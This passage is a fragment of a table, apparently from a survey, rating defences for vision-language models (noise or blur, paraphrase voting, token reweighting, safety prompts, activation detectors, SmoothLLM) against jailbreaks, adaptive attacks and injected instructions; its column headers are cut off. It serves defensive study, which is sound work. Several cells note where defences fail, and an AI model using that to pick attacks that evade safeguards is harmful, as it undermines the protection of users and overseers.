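| Noise, compression or blur | Effective, but noise fails against a fully adaptive attacker | – | Effective only when the text becomes hard to read | – |
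| Paraphrasing and voting (PDA) | Effective according to its developers | – | – | – |
| Token reweighting (DTR) | Effective against jailbreaks, adaptive attack only approximated | – | Effective against harmful requests | – |
| Correction from a caption (ShiftDC) | Weak | – | Effective against harmful requests | – |
| Safety prompts (AdaShield, reminders) | Effective against jailbreaks | – | Effective against harmful requests, mixed against injected instructions | – |
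| Activation detectors | – | Least effective against FATA | – | – |
| Image-text filters, instruction ranking, confirmation | – | – | – | – |
| Filters for improbable text, SmoothLLM | – | – | – | – |
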